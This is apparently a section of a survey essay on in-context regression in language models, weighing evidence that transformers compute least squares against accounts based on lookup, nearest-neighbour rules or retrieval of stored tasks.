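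Vacareanu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus could give a very different answer when it explained itself. On a wavy function with a true output of 30.86, the model answered 30.91 directly. When it explained itself, it said it was fitting a straight line, gave the wrong slope and intercept, and answered 40.69. On another function, it wrote down a linear formula and gave its value as 436.60, close to the true output of 434.54, but the formula works out to more than 3,600. The written steps can't have produced 436.60, so a model's explanation isn't good evidence of its method.

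The best design runs the same model at minimal and high thinking settings, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) does with Gemini 3 to study number handling. The paper also tests basic skills such as comparing magnitudes and arithmetic. Adding such tests to a regression experiment would help show whether a model failed to learn the function or failed to multiply.

### Linear functions in 2024

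Vacareanu and colleagues' best-known result comes from linear functions of three variables, only one of which affected the output. The labels had no noise apart from rounding. The last column shows each error divided by about 40, the expected error of always predicting zero.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Share of the error from predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 | 0.3% |
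| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 | 6% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 | 6% |
| Random forest | 5.32 | 13% |

Linear regression reached the rounding limit, and Claude 3 Opus came very close to it, though it was trained on text. Their predictions differed by at most 0.26 on average, because the gap between two predictors can't exceed the sum of their errors.

However, the task doesn't require a regression on 50 examples. Once a model has found the variable that matters, it can divide one output by one input to get the weight. Beating a random forest is also weak evidence, because a random forest averages the labels of examples in the same region and so, like a neighbour rule, is badly suited to linear functions.

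Claude 3 Opus did worse when more variables mattered. When three of the ten variables were relevant, both random forest and gradient boosting beat it. Fifty examples are plenty for least squares in ten dimensions, so the drop shows that the model wasn't running an exact regression on these prompts.

### Seventy neighbour rules

To test whether the language models were only averaging similar examples, Vacareanu and colleagues compared them with 70 versions of the nearest-neighbour rule, combining seven numbers of neighbours (from 1 to 11), two ways of weighting them and five distance measures. They picked the best version for each dataset afterwards, which favours the nearest-neighbour rule.

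The nine best methods were all language models on every dataset in this comparison except Friedman #1, a benchmark function of five variables from 1991. On that dataset, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 versions.

The scale of the inputs may help explain the exception. In Friedman #2, the output is roughly the product of two inputs, one ranging from about 126 to 1,759 and the other from 0 to 1. The published code for the neighbour rules doesn't rescale the inputs, so the second has almost no effect on the distance, even though it matters just as much to the output. Friedman #3 has the same problem. In Friedman #1 all five inputs range from 0 to 1, which makes the comparison fairer to the neighbour rules, and most of the language models did worse than at least one of them. The linear functions also had inputs on equal scales, so the language models' advantage there needs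 another explanation.

In a separate comparison, at least one of three neighbour rules beat Claude 3 Opus on functions computed by random neural networks. The evidence against a neighbour rule is therefore strong for simple formulas but weaker for irregular functions.

### Could the models have known the formulas?

Vacareanu and colleagues checked in several ways for contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. They invented five new formulas, on which Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank. They also tested Falcon 40B, whose training data is public, and it beat random forest and gradient boosting on a linear function of one variable. Searching that data for the test formulas would have made this check stronger.

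They also added the name of the Friedman function to the prompt, which might help a model that had memorised it. On Friedman #2, Claude 3 Opus's error fell from 6.4 to 5.4, while GPT-4's rose from 32.8 to 39.1. No change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the errors varied so much between prompts that the test could have missed a sizeable effect. Claude 3 Sonnet's average error doubled, mostly because one answer was off by more than 300, so comparisons like this should also report the median. A model might also recognise the formula from the numbers, in which case the name would add nothing.

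Nafar and colleagues object that the Friedman formulas are well known and that simple expressions closely approximate the new ones. Their example is the wavy function

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100),

which they give on a different scale and treat as a straight line. The objection is weak for this function, because the best straight line has a typical error of about 6 for inputs from 0 to 100, and eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. A better objection is that 50 examples lie about 2 apart on average while the waves are more than 30 long, so interpolating between nearby examples works well. The function makes recall unlikely but is a poor test against local methods.

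A further risk with real datasets is that a model may have memorised the rows. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who could not rule out memorisation of the benchmark as an explanation for some strong results on tables.

### Boolean functions and a frozen GPT-2

Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose work training transformers on Boolean functions is described in the previous section, also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on conjunctions and majority functions. They prompted the models with labelled strings of bits, using 100 random functions for each prompt length. On strings of up to 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. On strings of 15 bits, only GPT-4 did slightly better.

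Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits, so the models can't have memorised them all. But the test drew from much smaller classes. There are only 3⁷, or 2,187, conjunctions, for example, because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter. With only 128 possible inputs, the query also often matches or nearly matches an example, so a model that does as well as a nearest-neighbour rule on this test could be using one.

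In their second experiment, they froze the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained only a small network at each end, one to turn bit strings into GPT-2's internal vectors and one to read out the answer. This system was almost perfect on the task where a neighbour rule determines the correct labels. Some of GPT-2's attention heads put their attention weight on the label of the earlier input closest to the current one. These heads resemble induction heads, but they match inputs by similarity rather than exact repetition.

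A network of the same size with random frozen weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have learned the useful computation from text. This is good evidence that training on language can produce a neighbour rule, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 would use the rule on an ordinary prompt, because the added input network learned to put the data in a form that suited these heads. On conjunctions, frozen GPT-2 beat the neighbour rule but fell well short of a fully trained transformer.

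### Learning from examples and recalling facts

A prompt that says "mileage" and "used car price" lets a model use what it knows about cars. Nafar and colleagues measured this effect by changing what the prompt revealed. They used three real datasets, on university admissions, insurance costs and used cars, with up to three features, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B with four kinds of prompt:

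| Prompt | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Real names, real labels | Stored knowledge and the examples |
| Anonymous names, real labels | The examples |
| Real names, random labels | Stored knowledge, with misleading examples |
| Real names, no examples | Stored knowledge, plus the mean and spread of the outputs |

With 10 examples, real names gave much lower errors than anonymous ones. With 100 examples, the two were about equal, and both came close to ridge regression and random forest. Unrelated names gave the same results as anonymous ones, so the advantage of real names came from relevant knowledge and not from having words in the prompt.

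Random labels gave the worst results, and adding more examples made the results worse, so the models were using the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by contrast, pairing inputs with incorrect labels did little harm. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the models in that study already knew the classification tasks well and so had little to learn from the labels.

Random labels with the same mean and variance as the true outputs could also help distinguish regression from copying. Compared with always predicting the mean, copying one label gives twice the squared error, averaging three labels gives 1.33 times, and least squares with 100 examples and three features gives about 1.04 times. If the names are anonymous, a model's error on these prompts would show which of these methods it resembles.

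### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on random functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The functions had one to four inputs, and the prompts had up to 49 examples. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression and well below the expected error of the one-neighbour rule. The researchers conclude that the models don't simply recall earlier values from the prompt.

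The one-neighbour rule is a very weak baseline here. By the paper's figures, the function and the noise each have a variance of 0.001. Even if the nearest example is at exactly the same point as the query, the two labels contain independent noise, so the squared error averages 0.002, the same as for always predicting zero. A language model that beats this baseline could therefore still be averaging several neighbours, which would remove much of the noise.

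On some of the rougher functions, the models beat Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No method can do that on average if the regression uses the correct kernel and noise level, so either the difference is due to chance or the baseline was not quite optimal.

Language models may behave more like a nearest-neighbour rule on text. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compared the classifications of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with those of two standard classifiers, and all three models agreed more closely with nearest neighbours than with the other classifier. This is consistent with the regression results, since similar texts often have the same label.

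The most demanding baseline for tables of numbers is TabPFN, another in-context learner. It is a transformer pretrained on a huge variety of synthetic tables, and it predicts labels for new rows from labelled ones. It puts Garg's training method into practice with a much broader task prior than random linear functions. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that TabPFN and its relatives also work for forecasting time series after light data preparation. TabPFN contains no language model and can't use variable names.

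Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, compared TabPFN and other standard methods with five language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. They used 20 scientific datasets, six of them released after all five models' training cutoffs. When the prompts contained only numbers, the language models did about as well as the standard methods with 5 or 10 examples, but fell behind TabPFN with 25 or more.

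Using real variable names changed the result. The table gives the median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. The standard methods are TabPFN, tuned random forest and tuned XGBoost.

| Examples | Language models with names | Standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

With five examples, including the column names raised the language models' median R² by 0.34, which was nearly all of their score. With 100 examples, the names raised it by only 0.04. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit. Extended reasoning made little difference to accuracy.

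Ma and colleagues also built 25 tasks in which the examples left the answer open, much as short prompts do in linear regression. One task used the formula for how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The two inputs were equal in every example, so the numbers couldn't show which mattered more. When the inputs were unnamed, the models' predictions favoured neither overall, as expected from least squares, which gives equal weights to two identical inputs. Predictions followed the known formula once the inputs were named, and swapping the names usually reversed the inputs' predicted roles.

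When all five examples contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples, but much less than they did without names. The models differed widely in how much they relied on the names. On a scale from 0 (names have no effect) to 1 (examples have no effect), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. A regression test that leaves real names in the prompt therefore measures a different mixture of recall and learning in each model.

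Ma and colleagues found that four of the five models combined names and examples roughly as Bayesian updating would. They fitted a Bayesian model to prompts in which at most 5 of 20 examples contradicted the names, then predicted the names' influence when 8, 12, 16 or 20 examples contradicted them. For those four models, the correlation between predicted and observed values ranged from 0.87 to 0.997. But each correlation covers only four points on a falling curve, so many other rules in which the names gradually lose influence would fit about as well.

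## What matching the best estimator shows against lookup accounts

Tests on language models mix recall with learning from the prompt, so the clearest evidence against lookup comes from small transformers trained on random linear functions. Garg and colleagues infer from their model's accuracy that it "cannot be relying on memorization of training prompts or weight vectors". The argument runs as follows:

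1. A model that predicts by some kind of lookup can do no better than the best predictor that uses that kind of lookup.
2. On new linear functions in 20 dimensions, with 40 exact examples, even the best such predictor has a large error.
3. The trained model's error is 0.0006.
4. So the model doesn't predict by that kind of lookup.

The conclusion follows, but step 2 needs a separate calculation for each kind of lookup. Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples in the prompt gives an error of about 0.7, while using the best single weight vector from training gives 0.216.

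Copying the answer to a similar training prompt would do worse than either. The example inputs in a 40-example prompt contain 800 numbers. By a rough calculation, the closest of 32 million random sets of inputs is only about a tenth closer than an average one, so even the most similar stored prompt would have almost nothing in common with the new one.

None of these calculations covers a model that switches between retrieving stored tasks and fitting a line. Raventós and colleagues tested for this switching and found that the list of tasks had to be long enough for their transformers to predict like ridge regression on the listed tasks.

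An in-context learner with nearly optimal error must make nearly optimal predictions, so a lookup account can be right only if the lookup it describes gives nearly the least-squares answer on almost every ordinary prompt.

### Why regression might count as lookup

Least squares also predicts with a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, so someone who defines "lookup" broadly enough can accept all of the above and still say that the model looks up the labels and combines them cleverly. Whether this is a rival explanation depends on which predictions the broad definition rules out.

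Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models predict with a kernel smoother with a learned similarity measure. As evidence, they averaged the labels of the examples in a prompt, weighting each label by the attention a single head in GPT-J gave to its example. When GPT-J classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best head's averages agreed with its answers 89.2% of the time.

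GPT-J was right about 89.6% of the time, and the most accurate head was right 86.4% of the time. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on about 79% of reviews even if their errors were unrelated, so much of the agreement is expected from their accuracy alone. Picking the best of several hundred heads also inflates the measured agreement.

A kernel smoother's weights add up to one, so if every label in the prompt is the same, it must predict that label for any query, whatever the measure of similarity. For example, given (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 2, the smoother predicts 2 for the query (2, 1), while least squares predicts 6. This test can tell them apart even if similarities can be negative, which would let the smoother predict values outside the range of the labels when the labels differ.

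Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, defends a much broader notion. Each small step of gradient descent moves a network's weights by a sum of terms, one for each training example. The resulting change in the network's prediction for a new input z is also such a sum. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f(z) = Σ aᵢ K(z, zᵢ) + b,

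where b is the prediction before training and the zᵢ are the training inputs, which for an in-context learner are whole prompts. K measures how far the same changes in the weights affect both predictions. Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it.

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps, whereas Garg and colleagues used Adam. A more serious problem is that, as Domingos points out, the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. With such coefficients, the formula can express any function, for example by setting a₁ to the desired output divided by K(z, z₁) and the other coefficients and b to zero.

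The way training sets the coefficients limits the function, and the theorem covers every network trained in this way. It applies both to a transformer that copies the nearest label and to one that fits a line. A linear model trained by gradient descent is also a kernel machine, with the inner product as its kernel. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of these models look things up.

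The broad notion becomes more specific if we fix the similarity measure before training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied kernel regression that compares whole prompts with a fixed kernel, trained on a finite list of tasks. As the amount of training data grew, the regression first predicted from the average training task, then did fairly well on new tasks, and finally moved towards the stored training tasks.

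They also trained a network with fixed random features, which approximates this method, on only four carefully placed tasks in three dimensions. It predicted new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion samples. Success on new tasks is therefore compatible with lookup in this sense.

Near-optimal accuracy is much harder to reconcile with it. For tasks centred on zero, the function that the kernel learns in its middle phase is, in the notation used for the baselines,

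(1/(k + d + 1)) Σ yᵢ xᵢ·x.

A single gradient step of the best size has an error of 0.34 with 40 examples in Garg's setting, over five hundred times the transformer's. The kernel needs about 320,000 prompts to learn this function, by Turnbull and Simon's count. Extending the count suggests that learning the next corrections would take more than ten billion prompts, whereas Garg's model was trained on 32 million. So if "lookup" means comparing whole prompts by a fixed similarity measure, the transformer's accuracy is strong evidence against the lookup account. But if training can shape the similarity measure until the result is least squares, the lookup account no longer rules out anything that regression allows.

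Turnbull and Simon conclude instead that a model which generalises has merely underfitted the memorising solution. This describes training on a short list of tasks well, where perfect training would lead to retrieval. But in Garg's main experiment every prompt had a new weight vector, and least squares had the lowest expected loss.

### Whether a table could give the same answers

Even a perfect match in predictions doesn't show how the model produces them. The philosopher Ned Block makes this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. Whenever the user types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation whose beginning matches the exchange so far and types its next line.

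The list is finite, because people can type only a limited amount in an hour. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the argument to continuous inputs by rounding them finely enough, for example from 0.111… to 0.11. In the same way, a table could list every rounded regression prompt with its least-squares prediction. No test of outputs alone could distinguish this table from a program that calculates the predictions.

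An actual model cannot contain a table with an entry for every possible prompt, because there are too many prompts. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one reply to every 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Regression prompts exceed a small model's capacity after a single example, even if the table records only whether each input coordinate is positive. One example and a query have 40 coordinates, which makes 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns. Garg's model has 9.5 million parameters, which at 32 bits each hold about 300 million bits, too few to store even one bit per pattern. With 40 examples there are about 10²⁴⁶ patterns.

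If the table's entries followed a rule, the model could save space by storing the rule and working out each entry when needed. But it would then be computing its answers rather than looking them up.

The size of the table does not undermine Block's argument. He wanted to refute the view that being able to give sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and a machine that is possible only in principle suffices as a counterexample. But we want to know how a particular network works, so physical limits matter.

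Ruling out a lookup table still leaves several algorithms that reach nearly the same weights. Block holds that some kinds of internal processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, but he doesn't require all intelligent systems to work alike. Similarly, we can know that a model isn't using a table without knowing which algorithm it runs.

### Retrieving answers, tasks and procedures

In a more plausible lookup account, the model stores the method of regression itself. François Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), compares a language model to a database that contains both facts and millions of "vector programs", learned functions that transform one piece of text into another. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that selects a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The database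 is continuous, so a model can also interpolate between programs and retrieve more than training put in.

For regression, this means the examples select a stored line-fitting program and also serve as its input. That is almost certainly right about Garg's model in one respect. The network's weights don't change during the test, so any general method it uses must already be in them. A statistics package also has its method stored in advance, but it computes regression coefficients from the data rather than looking them up.

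Three things a model might store are easy to confuse. With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the answer to the query (2, 1) is 7.

- **A stored answer** is the number 7, filed under this exact prompt.
- **A stored task** is the weight vector (2, 3). The model has to recognise that the examples fit it, then multiply it by the query.
- **A stored procedure** is a way of getting from examples to weights. Neither 7 nor (2, 3) needs to be in the model.

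With the second label changed to 3.1, the store of answers has no matching entry. The store of tasks still gives 7 if (2, 3) is its closest vector, while the procedure gives the correct answer, 7.1. Garg's result rules out stored answers and single stored tasks as explanations of the model's success on new functions, but it doesn't rule out a stored procedure. No test on new linear functions could, because the procedure works on all of them.

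Chollet's account does conflict with the stronger claim that the model devised the method when it read the prompt. Garg's model learned to fit lines over 500,000 training steps on linear functions, so its success doesn't support that claim. A suitable test would use a kind of function that is absent from the training data and not handled well by any mixture of trained methods. The earlier results on unfamiliar kinds of function mostly support Chollet's account.

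Chollet has since limited his account of language models as retrieving stored programs. In a passage about OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, he writes that language models answering in a single pass struggle with novelty, but that o3 overcomes this by generating and executing its own programs, which are its written chains of reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest in abstract puzzles, names repeated refinement of a program for each task as the year's defining theme. Retrieval of stored programs is therefore an account of immediate answers, and we can't assume that it also covers models that reason at length.

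### How general a computed rule has to be

Hill and colleagues showed that transformers trained on one subspace fail outside it. Such a model may still have learned a real rule rather than a shortcut, since a real rule might not work everywhere.

That standard is too strict, because ordinary software fails it. A least-squares program in 32-bit arithmetic gives poor answers when the inputs are nearly dependent, but we still say it computes least squares. Success on the training examples alone is too lenient a standard, since a lookup table would meet it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and can't supply 13 × 12.

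A reasonable middle position is that a model computes a rule over a range if it gets the right answers there for cases that it hasn't stored and that don't resemble stored ones. By this standard, Garg's model computes a close approximation to least squares for Gaussian inputs and weights of about the usual size and for inputs confined to a random subspace, but not for inputs three times the usual size. A paper that reports "the model does linear regression" should also give the range.

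Kambhampati (2024) suggests a stricter view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, arguing that fine-tuning a language model on planning problems only turns planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval". If training on a kind of problem always has this effect, Garg's model retrieves by definition, and no result could show otherwise.

Kambhampati's own experiment points to a better criterion. His group took planning problems that GPT-4 could sometimes solve, including Blocks World problems, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order and GPT-4 solved about 30%. They then replaced the names of the objects and actions. This made the problems harder to recall from memory but no harder to solve, since standard planning programs still solve them. GPT-4's performance fell sharply.

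Regression allows an exact version of this test. If we rotate all the inputs in a prompt, including the query, and keep the labels, least squares and ridge regression make the same predictions, because both depend only on inner products between inputs. Retrieval from a list of tasks generally gives different predictions after the rotation.

Suppose a model stores the weight vectors (2, 3) and (1, −1) and uses whichever fits the example better. Given the example (1, 0) → 2 and the query (1, 1), it predicts 5. If we rotate both inputs by 90 degrees, the example becomes (0, 1) → 2, the query becomes (−1, 1), and the model predicts 1, whereas least squares predicts 2 in both cases.

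The rotation test, unlike the comparison with dMMSE, doesn't require us to know what the model has stored. It can't detect a neighbour rule, because rotation preserves distances. A model trained on a restricted set of inputs could also fail the test just because the rotated inputs are unfamiliar.

### From small transformers to language models

Garg's experiment shows that ordinary training can give a transformer weights that compute something close to least squares. This refutes the claim that transformers can only retrieve, but it is not evidence that any particular language model has such weights.

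Some writers overlook this gap. Yetman, for example, argues that language models are not lookup tables and cites the experiments of Garg and of Raventós as further evidence, although those models were not trained on text. One of his two main cases, Othello-GPT, is also a transformer trained on a single task, with lists of moves from the board game Othello as its data. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, even when its training data left out a quarter of the game tree. This is strong evidence against a table of memorised games, but only for a model trained on Othello.

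In his other case, which is closer to the question, researchers gave a pretrained GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. This was 36% when the researchers systematically rotated the pairing of codes and names, which made the pairs unlikely to be in the training text, and 13% when they paired them randomly. The model can't have recalled the rotated pairs and must have used the structure of the examples, though it was still wrong most of the time.

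Training a model only to predict doesn't by itself limit it to retrieval. Garg's model learned only to predict the next output in a sequence, and it came close to the best possible estimator. This weakens Kambhampati's claim that nothing in the training of language models suggests they can do principled reasoning. Language models have far more capacity than Garg's model, and text contains many numerical patterns that a general method would help predict. Some language models have also done nearly as well as linear regression on simple functions with random weights.

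The result may not carry over directly to language models, because Garg's model was trained on only one problem, with a loss suited to it, whereas regression is a tiny part of what helps a language model predict text. Language models are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't affect a general rule. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites experiments by Fatemi and colleagues in which changing only how the text described a graph made accuracy vary by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The order of the examples also affects their predictions, which counts against exact least squares. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel account can't explain this effect.

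A system's accuracy may also come from something other than the language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes three forecasting systems built around language models that did as well or better after researchers removed the language model. A system that sends its data to a regression program resembles a chess player in Block's paper, whose excellent moves are not evidence of his own ability because he plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other.

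Kambhampati's tests cover only GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they can't show how later models plan. He claims that models do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding text word by word from learned patterns, so a model can produce a new sentence without contradicting his claim.

Yetman replies that approximate retrieval is compatible with his view. He imagines a translator that has learned the French words for "cat" and "kitten" and matches new words to these by shared letter pairs. It would translate "kitty" as *chaton*, the word for kitten, which requires it to represent features of its input. This seems right, but the conclusion is modest, because a nearest-neighbour rule can also use learned features, and it still fails on linear functions in 20 dimensions.

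The small-model results therefore make it plausible that a language model could compute a regression in context, but only tests on a particular model can show whether that model does.

### Observations that would decide each claim

| Claim | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model averages labels from the prompt | It returns the common label whenever all the labels are equal | Accurate predictions outside the range of the labels |
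| The model retrieves stored answers | Much higher accuracy on training prompts than on new prompts of the same kind | Equal accuracy on both |
| The model retrieves stored tasks | Its predictions match dMMSE, including dMMSE's mistakes on new tasks | Its predictions match ridge regression on listed and new tasks where dMMSE differs |
| The model computes least squares over a stated range | Predictions close to least squares throughout the range, including on short prompts | Large differences from least squares within the range |
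| The model runs a particular algorithm | Changing an internal quantity changes the output as the algorithm predicts | The output stays the same or changes in another way |
| The model can only apply procedures learned in training | Repeated failure on kinds of function absent from training | Near-optimal predictions on a kind of function that no trained procedure handles |
| Transformers can only look things up | Every trained transformer does no better than the best lookup predictor | One trained transformer does much better, as Garg's did |
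| A given language model computes regression in context | It matches least squares on random functions, whatever the names, format or order of the examples | Its accuracy depends heavily on names, format or order |
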